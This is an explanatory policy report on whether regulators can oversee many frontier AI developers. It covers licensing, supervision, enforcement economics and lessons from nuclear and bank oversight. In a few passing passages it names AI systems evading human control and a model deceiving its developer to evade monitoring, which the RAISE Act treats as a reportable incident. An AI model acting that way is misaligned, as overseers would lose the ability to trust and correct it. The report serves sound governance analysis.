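# Regulatory monitoring capacity and the number of frontier AI developers

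## What overseeing a frontier AI developer involves

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. Governments in Europe and the United States have begun to put legal duties on these companies, mainly out of concern that a very capable model could do large-scale harm through misuse or accident. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for such rules, lists worrying abilities such as helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, or evading human control.

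Legal duties do little unless someone checks that companies meet them, and checking takes people. A regulator's monitoring capacity is the amount of competent oversight it can deliver in a year, which depends on its staff and their skills, its legal access to the companies, its money and its tools. Whether that capacity can extend from a handful of developers to hundreds is unsettled. The answer depends a good deal on what the checking involves, which in turn depends on how developers build and distribute their models.

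### From training run to daily use

A frontier model starts with a training run, in which the developer passes an enormous amount of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Computers tune these numbers until the network gets good at a simple task, usually predicting the next fragment of text. This produces surprisingly broad abilities. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars in 2023, and noted that running a finished model costs vastly less.

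Laws usually identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Legal duties begin at a compute threshold, which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets at 10²⁶ FLOP. An overseer could review the developer's plans and protection against theft before training begins, or review tests of the partially trained model during training.

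The next stage is easy to overlook because the public has no part in it. Contract workers test the new model and employees use it in their own work. Some models never go past this stage, because the company plans to sell what the model helps it invent rather than the model itself. A thief could take the weights at this stage as well as later. Outsiders can see none of this unless the company cooperates or they have a legal right to ask. The RAISE Act creates roughly that kind of right by requiring large developers to send the state government summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months.

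Developers release models in one of two ways. Many keep the weights on computers they control and sell access through a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The developer can then watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Weights also sometimes leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for access. Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted them on several websites within a week.

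Just before release is therefore a natural time to examine a model. One examination then covers every copy that follows, at least until somebody changes the model. If the model runs as a service, the overseer can also have the developer fix problems months later. Once the weights are open, though, a fix reaches only the people who choose to install it.

And people do change models. A fine-tuner trains an existing model further to alter its behaviour or abilities, often for very little money. In March 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though later work suggested that the method did not match the larger model's abilities. At the end of the chain stand the deployers, organisations that use a model in a product or in their own work without having trained it: a hospital that takes notes with one, say, or a bank that answers customers with one.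 (The verb has a different sense in the RAISE Act, where to "deploy" is the developer's own act of making a model available to others.)

Deployers and ordinary users can make a model more capable without retraining it, by connecting it to a search engine or a calculator or by finding a better way to phrase a question. These changes alone can make a risk assessment from release day out of date. An overseer could examine what a fine-tuner had changed or what a deployer had connected the model to, but would first have to find the fine-tuner or deployer.

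### Four jobs that go by the name of oversight

Oversight can refer to at least four jobs: licensing, inspection, supervision and incident follow-up. A regulator may do all of them or only one, and the workload of each job grows for different reasons.

Licensing requires a regulator's permission to begin or continue an activity, and the regulator can withdraw that permission. Air travel, drug manufacturing and banking all have versions of it. Anderljung and colleagues describe two points at which an AI developer might need a licence, before releasing a model widely or before training it. To get a training licence, the developer would show, for example, that its security could prevent theft of the model's weights and that it had assessed the risks before starting the training run. In 2023, they thought that licensing the models of that time could burden developers out of proportion to the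 risk, and they reserved the idea for activities with a real prospect of large-scale harm.

A regulator can license companies, in which case its work grows with the number of companies, or it can license each training run or release, in which case its work grows with the number of models, including new versions of old ones. Under the second approach, a single busy developer could keep an office occupied all year. When the regulator must judge each product acceptable before it can be sold, as with medicines, this is usually called product approval.

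Some rules resemble licensing but are much less demanding. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the state's business law, from 1 January 2027 no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the supervising office's costs. The statement has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contact people, but the section does not require the office to decide whether a model is safe. Ten times as many developers would therefore mean ten times as many forms, which would be manageable.

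Inspection means checking a particular thing at a particular time against a requirement. Inspectors may check a building (such as the data centre that holds a developer's weights), a set of records, or the model itself. In the European Union, for example, the AI Office can obtain access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it. The office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of these models, and it has held this power since 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Officials could run their own tests and compare the results with the company's paperwork.

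An inspector's workload grows with the number of sites and models and with how often each must be re-inspected. The number of companies is only a rough guide to that workload. A developer with six data centres and four current models takes more work to inspect than two small developers with one model each, and a merger between developers would not by itself reduce the number of data centres to inspect.

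Supervision is more continuous. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research institute GovAI, Wills defines it by two elements: officials may demand non-public information outside any formal investigation, and they have discretion over how to act on what they learn. The approach is modeled on bank supervision, in which officials read internal documents, interview employees at every level and evaluate new products before they reach the market. Discretion allows supervisors to begin with informal advice and take stronger measures if the company does not respond.

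A supervisor who sits in on an AI developer's internal meetings might learn that a new model has become much better at breaking into computer systems, which the company has not announced. She could ask for the test results, find them thin, and hold up the release until the developer has run better tests. A published rulebook could hardly have specified in advance which test to ask for, and that is much of Wills's case for supervision in a field that changes this fast. The AI Office already works a little like this. WSGR Data Advisor reports that it prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and may use its formal powers if those don't settle the matter.

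The work of supervision grows mainly with the number of firms. A supervisor has to know a company's people, systems and ways of making decisions, and little of that knowledge carries over to other companies. The work continues even in a quiet year, because supervisors have to keep watching to know that nothing is wrong. Supervision is probably the largest part of the expert staff time needed to oversee one company properly for a year. A shortage of good people also does the most damage in supervision. Wills concedes that supervisors can become too deferential to companies that know more and pay far better. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the firms it oversees instead of the public.

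Incident follow-up begins when the regulator receives a report. Its staff decide how serious the incident is, find out what happened and make sure someone fixes the cause. Suppose a model deceives its developer to evade the company's monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke such behaviour. If the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, it is a critical safety incident under the RAISE Act, and the developer has 72 hours to report it to a state office, which must review the report.

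Here the workload grows with the number of incidents, which depends on how capable the models are and how many people use them and for what, but only loosely on how many companies trained them. One very popular model may well lead to more reports than twenty obscure ones. The legal definition of an incident matters at least as much. New York's is narrow. Apart from the kind of deception just described, it covers only events that involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, which the act sets at more than fifty people killed or seriously hurt or more than a billion dollars of damage. A regulator would receive many more reports under a law that also counted near misses.

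In practice, the four jobs depend on one another. The scheme in Wills's essay relies on a law that bans companies from certain activities, such as training above a compute threshold, unless they submit to supervision. Revoking a company's licence is the last resort. An incident report may prompt a site inspection. A regulator that does only one of the four jobs will often lack either the information or the power it needs to act.

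### The rules as they stand in December 2026

The EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025 and became enforceable in August 2026, though models already on sale before the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, leaves companies to design and disclose their own risk practices and has government bodies verify them, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). New York has opened registration, but its RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed an act requiring yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The act starts in 2027, according to Chip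 Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Federal arrangements are voluntary. In August, the White House finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Six companies signed a safety accord on 29 September and have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) found no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of these arrangements requires a developer to wait for an official to judge a model safe.

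### Why the number of developers might matter

Close oversight requires people who understand frontier models well enough to question the people building them, and governments must compete with the industry to hire these experts. The number of developers a regulator can oversee properly is its monitoring capacity divided by the capacity each developer requires. A hypothetical agency with sixty suitable experts could assign six to each of ten developers, but fewer than one to each of a hundred. Those who argue that monitoring capacity limits how many developers can be overseen expect the limit to be a handful of companies, and certainly not hundreds. If they are right, a policy that multiplies the number of frontier developers also weakens the oversight of each one, whatever its effects on competition or innovation.

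The central objection is that developers are the wrong thing to count, because a model's abilities spread easily, through open release, imitation or theft, to people whom no regulator can reach. Anderljung and colleagues call this the "proliferation problem". An agency could know everything worth knowing about five developers and still not know how someone fine-tuned an open-weight model last week, or what a deployer in another country has since connected it to. Limiting the number of developers would make their conduct easier to monitor, but it would not reduce the number of people who already have a copy of a model.

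## The argument that a few developers can be overseen and hundreds cannot

The argument from monitoring capacity has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Adequate oversight of a frontier developer takes deep knowledge of that particular company.
2. Gaining that knowledge and keeping it current takes many expert staff per company.
3. Such experts are scarce, and a regulator cannot hire many more of them quickly.
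4. Only a few companies develop models dangerous enough to need oversight this close.
5. Close oversight is therefore feasible now, and would fail if the few became hundreds.

Different writers have contributed parts of this argument. Anderljung and colleagues gave an early form of it. They wanted regulators to have much more information about frontier development, warned that industry can more easily capture a regulator that lacks expertise, and urged governments to make recruiting AI experts a priority.

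In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the full version of his argument, Wills sets three conditions for close supervision to be worth its risks: no other kind of regulation can do the job, the aim is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve that aim. He thinks supervising developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta meets all three. The number of developers matters most to the third condition, since a method that works on four companies might not work on four hundred. Wills hopes that public service and real decision-making authority will attract good people to the regulator despite the lower pay.

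Some papers defend the premise that dangerous developers are few. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reasoned that frontier training was becoming so expensive that international governance could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that the law can be applied to so small a group "without a massive near-term boost in state capacity". But Ball doubts that a central government regulator could keep up with even a few firms, and would rather have competing private bodies, authorised by government, do the checking.

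Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, writes that a less concentrated industry, with more developers, would be harder to monitor and might overwhelm the British government institute that tests frontier models. Caputo also suspects that the EU's regulators have been tacitly relying on having only a few leading companies to track.

Some critics of licensing agree that nobody could police hundreds of developers, but conclude that licensing will fail because the number of developers won't stay small. The essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, written when GPT-4 was among the best models, points out that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. If language models follow the same trend, restricting who may build them buys "a few years of time" at most, after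 which too many people will be able to afford to do it.

### Which costs grow with the number of companies

Only part of an overseer's work grows with the number of companies. *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1992) distinguishes the fixed costs of enforcing a law from the costs that rise with the number of offenders. For AI developers, it helps to split the costs that rise further.

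| Cost | Example | What makes it grow | Premise it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Designing a test for help with biological weapons | Changes in the technology | 2: the larger the fixed share, the fewer experts each extra company takes |
| Per company | Learning who makes safety decisions and whether managers heed warnings | The number of companies | 1 and 2: this is the cost they describe |
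| Per model | Testing a new release or a major update | The number of models and updates | 4: a few companies can still produce a great many models |
| Per incident | Finding out why a model evaded monitoring | The number of incidents and the legal definition of one | 3: incidents pull scarce experts off other work without warning |

Caputo suggests that if there are too many companies to follow, regulators could instead follow the sources of progress, such as a new training method, because there will probably be fewer of them. Regulators could also monitor similar models as a group. Under both proposals, the amount of work would depend less on the number of companies. But neither would do much to reveal that a company's managers had ignored a bad test result, and Caputo concedes that both depend on being able to predict where risks will come from.

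Regulating companies instead of models is probably the more sensible design, but it makes the regulator's workload depend more heavily on the number of companies. Ball reports that developers update their models' weights almost weekly. At that rate, five developers with one leading model each would produce about 250 updates a year, far too many for a regulator to clear one by one. Ball therefore proposes regulating the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) develop this idea and suggest that the rules might apply to any company whose yearly spending on AI research or computing power passes a certain level.

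Outside help could reduce the work a regulator has to do for each company. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* argues that incident reports and third-party audits under government oversight would let officials learn about risks without drastically increasing their own capacity. That eases the regulator's hiring problem more than the shortage of qualified people, since the auditors need much the same skills.

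### A team for every company

Suppose a regulator assigns a team of 15 to 20 specialists to each developer, as the US Federal Reserve has done for each of the largest American banks. Overseeing five developers would then require 75 to 100 people. Fifty would require 750 to 1,000, and three hundred would require 4,500 to 6,000.

Finding enough specialists may be harder than paying them. At $300,000 each, for example, 6,000 specialists would cost $1.8 billion a year, while Caputo describes AI companies as putting hundreds of billions of dollars into infrastructure. A levy on the industry could cover the cost, although it would burden three hundred small developers more than five giants. Even with the money, an agency that started with 100 specialists and grew by a quarter every year would take a little over ten years to reach 1,000 and about eighteen to reach 6,000.

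The argument therefore depends on the word "quickly" in the third premise, because companies have to reach the frontier faster than a government can recruit people to oversee them. If the number of dangerous developers rose slowly over two decades, hiring could keep pace and the conclusion would not follow. The argument would also weaken if AI tools took over much of the examiners' work, though someone would still have to judge whether to trust the tools.

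### Fewer examinations and larger fines

Economists who study law enforcement would question whether every company needs a monitoring team. A regulator could examine a few companies each year and fine violators heavily enough that the others comply.

The idea goes back to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. Becker treated offenders as ordinary decision-makers who break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and resources some other way. Catching them costs the public money, because it takes police and courts, while a fine mostly moves money from one party to another. So a government can halve the chance of detection, double the fine, and get the same deterrence for less money. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the work that followed, give the basic formula. If an act does harm *h* and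 the chance of detection is *p*, the fine should be *h/p*, so that the expected fine equals the harm. A regulator that only wants to make cheating unprofitable can replace the harm in the formula with the cheat's gain.

A regulator that can carry out ten full examinations a year could examine each of five developers twice. With 200 developers, each would have a 5% chance of being examined in a given year. Even if examiners always spot cheating when they look, the fine needed to deter cheating would then be at least 20 times what the company gained by it (1 ÷ 0.05), whereas with five developers a fine slightly larger than the gain would be enough.

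Fines of that size exceed legal limits. The EU's AI Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion can therefore be fined at most €300 million. If it has a 5% chance of being examined, the expected fine is €15 million, or 0.15% of turnover. Skipping a few weeks of safety testing to beat a competitor to market could easily be worth more than that. If the company expects two examinations a year, it has to take the full €300 million into account.

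Raising the cap would help only up to a point, because no company can pay more than it owns and a catastrophe could cost far more than that. Polinsky and Shavell discuss the partial solution of punishing the dangerous act instead of the harm. Their example is a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. The fine for using the tank can be smaller than the fine for a spill, since most bad tanks never leak. An AI developer could similarly be fined for poor security or skipped tests. But someone would have to find the bad tank before it leaks, which again requires examiners. Suspending a licence or prosecuting executives avoids the cap on fines, but both still depend on detection.

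Examiners' mistakes weaken deterrence further. Suppose examiners clear a share *a* of the cheats they examine and penalise a share *b* of the honest companies. A fine *F* then deters cheating only if the gain from cheating is below *p*(1 − *a* − *b*)*F*. If examiners miss 30% of cheats and penalise 10% of honest companies, the fine in the 200-company case has to be about 33 times the gain instead of 20. Examiners who barely know a company will presumably make more of both mistakes, so even a system built on sampling needs examiners who know the companies well.

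The evidence on whether inspections and fines work is fairly encouraging, though it comes from settings far from AI. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when either the fine or the chance of being caught rose. Factories are a closer comparison. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants, choosing the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times. In simulations based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as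 much as the same number of random ones.

A sensible regulator that could examine ten of 200 developers would concentrate on the worrying ones rather than give each a 5% chance of an examination. Those ten examinations would then achieve more than the simple calculation suggests. But the regulator would have to know which developers were worrying. The Indian regulator did well by targeting even though its information on pollution was poor. An AI regulator might struggle more, because a developer's most worrying model may be one it has not released or even announced.

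Companies also comply more than the expected fines would predict. The US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it observes, and the expected penalties are small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms often obey. One explanation, from a 1988 model by Winston Harrington, is that a regulator can sort firms into a trusted group that it seldom inspects and a distrusted group that it inspects heavily, so firms comply to stay trusted. The paper *Regulatory Dealing* offers another explanation, in which the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. Either approach could help a small AI regulator oversee many developers, if the public can tolerate the violations that remain.

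### When one failure is too many

Polinsky and Shavell show that the best enforcement policy deliberately leaves some offences undeterred, because preventing the last few would cost more than the harm they cause. This makes sense for speeding or ordinary pollution, where one more violation adds a little more harm, but much less sense where a single failure could kill thousands of people. A regulator then cares less about the average developer than about the chance that at least one developer fails.

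Suppose, for illustration, that each developer independently has a 1% chance of a catastrophic failure in a given year. The chance of at least one failure among *n* developers is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for five developers and about 87% for 200.

To bring the chance of at least one failure among the 200 developers back down to 5%, the regulator would have to reduce each developer's chance of failure to about one in 4,000, a fortieth of what it was before. The same staff would have to oversee each company better than they oversaw the original five, while covering forty times as many companies. If thinner oversight instead raised each developer's chance of failure to 2%, the chance of at least one failure would be about 98%. Heavy fines help only with failures that more care would have prevented, and regulators impose them after the damage is done.

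This is the best reason to think that methods that work for thousands of ordinary businesses might not work for frontier AI. But the 87% figure depends on doubtful assumptions.

### Common causes, unequal danger and large companies

Failures at different developers will often share causes, such as a flawed training method or a piece of software that they all use. If every failure came from a shared cause, the chance of a failure would be 1% whether there were five developers or 200, although they would all fail together. A mixture seems more realistic. If half of each developer's 1% came from a shared cause and half from its own mistakes, the chance of at least one failure among 200 would still be about 63%, so shared causes have to dominate before they make much difference to the argument.

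Having only a few developers also creates shared weaknesses in the applications built on their models. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* points out that when thousands of applications run on the same model, an attacker who finds one vulnerability can exploit it in all of them. Five developers may fail less often than 200 would, but each failure could affect more people.

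The assumption of equal danger matters more. Suppose five leading developers each have a 1% chance of failure and the other 195 each have a 0.01% chance. The chance of at least one failure is then about 7%, compared with 87% if all 200 had a 1% chance, and a regulator could reasonably spend most of its time on the five. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour this sort of focus. They warn that a fixed compute threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, which draws a regulator with little technical expertise away from the risks that matter most. The number of developers that need close oversight therefore depends partly on where policymakers choose to set the cutoff.

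It is less clear how long such a line would hold. Ball estimates that a given AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year or so, so the 195 companies behind the leaders may soon have the capabilities that made the leaders dangerous. Ball replies that watching the frontier shows governments what many more people will soon be able to do. If they use the time to prepare, for instance by fixing vulnerable software, the same capability may be less dangerous when it spreads. But if some capabilities stay dangerous however well people prepare, hundreds of developers would need oversight. Belfield expected the number to stay small because frontier training would become ever more expensive, but he acknowledged that better algorithms or training spread across many sites could undermine that expectation.

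The staffing figures are also based on the assumption that a large company is no harder to oversee than a small one, which can't be right. Suppose instead that overseeing a company takes ten people plus two for each of its models. Five companies with ten models each then need 150 people, and fifty companies with one model each need 600. Ten times as many companies need only four times as many staff, because the total number of models is the same. The failure calculation has a similar weakness, because if the risk comes from each training run, five companies with forty runs each are about as risky as 200 companies with one run each.

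Large companies can also be harder to discipline. Anderljung and colleagues caution that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator has enough expertise. A regulator with only five developers to watch may know them all well and still hesitate to withdraw a licence, because doing so would close a fifth of the industry.

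## Resident inspectors and dedicated teams in nuclear power and banking

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has long had a team for each of the largest banks. These programs provide figures for the cost of overseeing each firm. Two expensive failures also happened while these overseers were in place.

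### Inspectors who work at the plant

A resident inspector is a government inspector whose permanent workplace is the regulated site. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, tried resident inspection between 1974 and 1976, and the NRC adopted it in 1977, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*. Twenty inspectors were working at plants in 1978. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the NRC hurried to expand the programme, and by 1981 it had inspectors at every operating plant.

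The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aimed to have 49 inspectors on site by the end of September 1979 but had 40, according to NRC figures from the time, partly because it had sent people to deal with the Three Mile Island accident. Its target for a year later was 157 inspectors at 86 sites, including construction sites and fuel facilities. By the end of November 1979, 57 were in place and the agency had selected another 60 for transfer. A regulator can evidently expand very fast if it can reassign trained staff, but a new AI regulator would have none to reassign.

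Each plant now has at least two residents. The NRC put the total at about 150 in 2022, including some at fuel facilities and construction sites. In January 2026 the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) counted 55 operating plants, with 94 reactors between them. (The NRC oversees hospitals and other small users of radioactive material much more lightly.)

In an ordinary week, resident inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' log, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the plant has fixed the problems it recorded. They also ask employees whether anything worries them, and sometimes inspect at night or weekends. Their managers in the regional office should talk to them several times a week, under the rules in the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*. The agency publishes their assessments every quarter.

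Two generalists can't cover everything, so the regional offices send specialists in subjects such as engineering, radiation protection and security. In each four-year period until 2026, a plant could expect one 490-hour engineering inspection by a large team and three narrower ones of 210 hours each, an average of 280 hours a year. In total, a typical site received about 2,000 hours of direct inspection a year, according to NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). That is only about one full-time job's worth of hours, excluding preparation, travel and writing up.

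Plant owners pay for most of the cost of inspection. In a letter to the NRC, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) distinguished the service fees the agency charges for particular work, the annual fees it charges licence holders, and the costs that the law excludes from recovery. A new plant therefore brings in money for its own inspectors, but the NRC still has to recruit and train them.

Some evidence suggests that having inspectors on site all the time helps. Over ten years, inspectors made 972 findings under the procedure for checking how plants identify and fix their own problems. Only 12 rated above the lowest level of significance, and the large team that visited every two years found none of the 12. NRC staff concluded that residents and regional inspectors were more likely to catch serious problems in their daily work and in yearly follow-ups of selected issues.

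### From a finding to a shutdown

The NRC colour-codes findings by risk, from green through white and yellow to red. Manual chapter 0305 (NRC, 2026) sets out how the agency responds. A plant whose findings are all green receives only the standard inspections. A white finding usually brings an extra inspection to review the plant's explanation of what went wrong. After a yellow finding, inspectors also check for themselves how far the problem extends. Several yellow findings, or one red, lead to a much larger inspection, an outside assessment of the plant's safety culture and a meeting with the commissioners who run the agency. If the NRC loses confidence that the owner can operate the plant safely, it orders a shutdown.

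Few plants reach the higher levels of oversight. For 2025, the NRC (2026) placed 90 of 95 reactors in the best category, five in the second and none lower. The agency can therefore focus most of its extra effort on a few sites, much as in Harrington's model.

The NRC's record with fifty-five plants suggests that close oversight can cover more than five or ten sites. But the agency took years to build the programme, and the plants change slowly. Most of what an inspector learns about a reactor is still true a year later, which is unlikely to be the case for a frontier AI developer.

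### Fewer hours from 2026

A 2024 law and a 2025 executive order directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reduce the burden on the industry. In February 2026 its staff proposed cutting standard inspection hours by 38% while keeping two resident inspectors at each plant.

| Type of inspection | Hours per site per year, before | Hours proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
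| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem-fixing and event follow-up | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The security figure could end up as high as 170, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

The staff based their case on the industry's record. The yearly number of events that might have led to an accident had fallen by about 60% in 25 years, and emergency shutdowns were about half as common as in the early 2000s. Some of the savings come from inspecting companies instead of sites. If an owner runs part of its emergency planning centrally for several plants, inspectors need to check that part only once.

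The staff also acknowledged that without large team inspections, the agency might miss some hidden faults and be slower to notice the early signs of a plant in decline. A formal dissent inside the agency concerned a related plan to record fewer minor findings, and the Midwestern regional office declined to concur.

The commissioners approved the changes in March and cut engineering inspections further. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) provides for a 175-hour team inspection every three years, rather than every year as the staff had proposed. This averages about 58 hours a year, down from 280. But the commissioners kept a smaller version of the team inspection of how plants fix problems, which the staff had wanted to drop from the routine programme, so the final total will differ somewhat from the staff's.

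Since 18 May 2026, NRC inspectors no longer report every deficiency as a finding, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Under the staff's design, a problem that might make equipment less reliable later but has had no effect yet counts as minor. The plant must still fix it, but the public record and the system used to decide which plants need more attention will contain fewer early warnings.

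Licensing and inspection also draw on the same people. The commissioners want regional inspectors to learn licensing work as the agency's resources move from oversight to licensing. *Nuclear Power*, published in September by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that the NRC expects a big increase in applications for advanced reactors. Regulators can also come under pressure from government, not only from industry. Camacho (2026), in *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up*, connected the inspection cuts with a reorganisation pushed by the Trump administration. President Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. In its letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee asked whether the NRC had properly weighed the combined effect of all the reforms on safety and independent oversight.

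### Teams for the largest banks

In 2014, the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank holding companies, according to *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017). These teams totaled 120 to 160 people, about as many as all the NRC's resident inspectors. So roughly 150 people can cover 55 nuclear plants or eight very large banks, depending on how much there is to know about each and how quickly it changes.

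A frontier AI developer is probably more like a bank than a nuclear plant. Its products change every few months, and much of the evidence about its safety is in documents, software and what its employees know, so an inspector would learn little by walking round the building. If the comparison is right, the earlier assumption of 15 to 20 specialists per developer is more realistic than two or three, at least for the largest developers.

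A team supervising a bank works mainly from the reports the bank's managers use to run the business, and examines particular subjects in more depth. According to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, outsiders know little about this work because it depends on confidential information and many supervisory actions are confidential too.

A team that studies one bank for years can come to accept its habits as normal. Horizontal reviews, in which specialists examine the same subject at several banks at once, help counter this by showing which bank is weakest. Yearly stress tests, for example, assess whether each bank's capital would survive a severe recession. An AI regulator could compare developers' security or their tests for dangerous capabilities in the same way, but the comparison would be less useful if it had only one or two developers to monitor.

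Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2016), in *The Economics of Bank Supervision*, combined a theoretical model with records of the hours that Federal Reserve supervisors worked. Larger banks took more hours, but hours rose more slowly than assets, which suggests economies of scale. One bank with $500 billion in assets would then take fewer hours than ten banks with $50 billion each. Supervisors also shifted hours between banks in times of stress, a sign that the Fed did not have enough staff to do everything at once. These results support the argument that fewer developers would be easier to oversee, if AI companies resemble banks in this respect.

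The Fed had about 4,500 supervisory staff in 2015, some 50% more than before the 2008 financial crisis, according to Lucca and Townsend. The Fed's review of the Silicon Valley Bank failure found that staff numbers fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while banking industry assets grew by 37%. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced that the supervision division at its Washington headquarters would shrink by about 30%, to some 350 people, by the end of 2026. That figure excludes the regional Reserve Banks' examiners.

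### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to bear the load, still held back the high-pressure water.

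For years, boric acid had built up on the lid, air coolers inside the containment building had needed repeated cleaning, and rust had clogged the filters of the radiation monitors. NRC inspectors knew about several of these warning signs. But small boric acid leaks were common at such plants, and the inspectors had little training in what the deposits could do to steel. GAO investigated the case in 2004 and found that the NRC had also inspected less and asked fewer questions because it regarded the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer.

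The company, FirstEnergy, had told the NRC that it was inspecting and cleaning the lid properly. In 2006 it admitted that employees had knowingly misled the agency, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

The NRC had one more chance to catch the damage in 2001, when cracked nozzles turned up at other plants. It asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until Davis-Besse's next refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then let it run until mid-February 2002. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the staff had allowed the delay partly to spare FirstEnergy the cost.

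More resident inspectors would have helped only if they had recognised what the deposits meant, and they could not have made headquarters issue the order. The NRC's colour-coded ladder made no difference either, because it starts with a finding and nobody had treated the deposits as a serious finding.

The 2026 inspection plan includes fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion. The staff justified the reduction with survey data and the industry's performance. This may be reasonable, since many plants have replaced their reactor lids with more resistant ones. But a good record was also the reason for asking fewer questions at Davis-Besse.

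### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors had found many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems before it failed. The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and about 94% of its deposits were above the government insurance limit. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion. They were trying to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day when regulators closed the bank.

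The Fed's review, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, came out that April. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had criticised how it managed liquidity (its ability to pay depositors on demand) in late 2021 and downgraded its management rating in the summer of 2022, but they still rated its liquidity as satisfactory. They had also noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk and were preparing a downgrade over these when the bank collapsed.

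Barr gave several reasons for the delay. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and when it moved into the Fed's programme for larger banks, it got a new supervisory team that needed time to form its own view. Supervisors also felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Four years earlier, in a study of how bank regulators followed up their concerns, GAO had mentioned the worry that good economic results could hide weak risk management.

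AI developers can grow at least as fast as Silicon Valley Bank did. If a supervisor takes a year to understand a company and another year to get agreement on a warning, the warning may no longer describe the company accurately. Deadlines would help, with stronger measures following automatically if the company misses them. They would remove some of the discretion that Wills values in supervision, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors used their discretion to wait.

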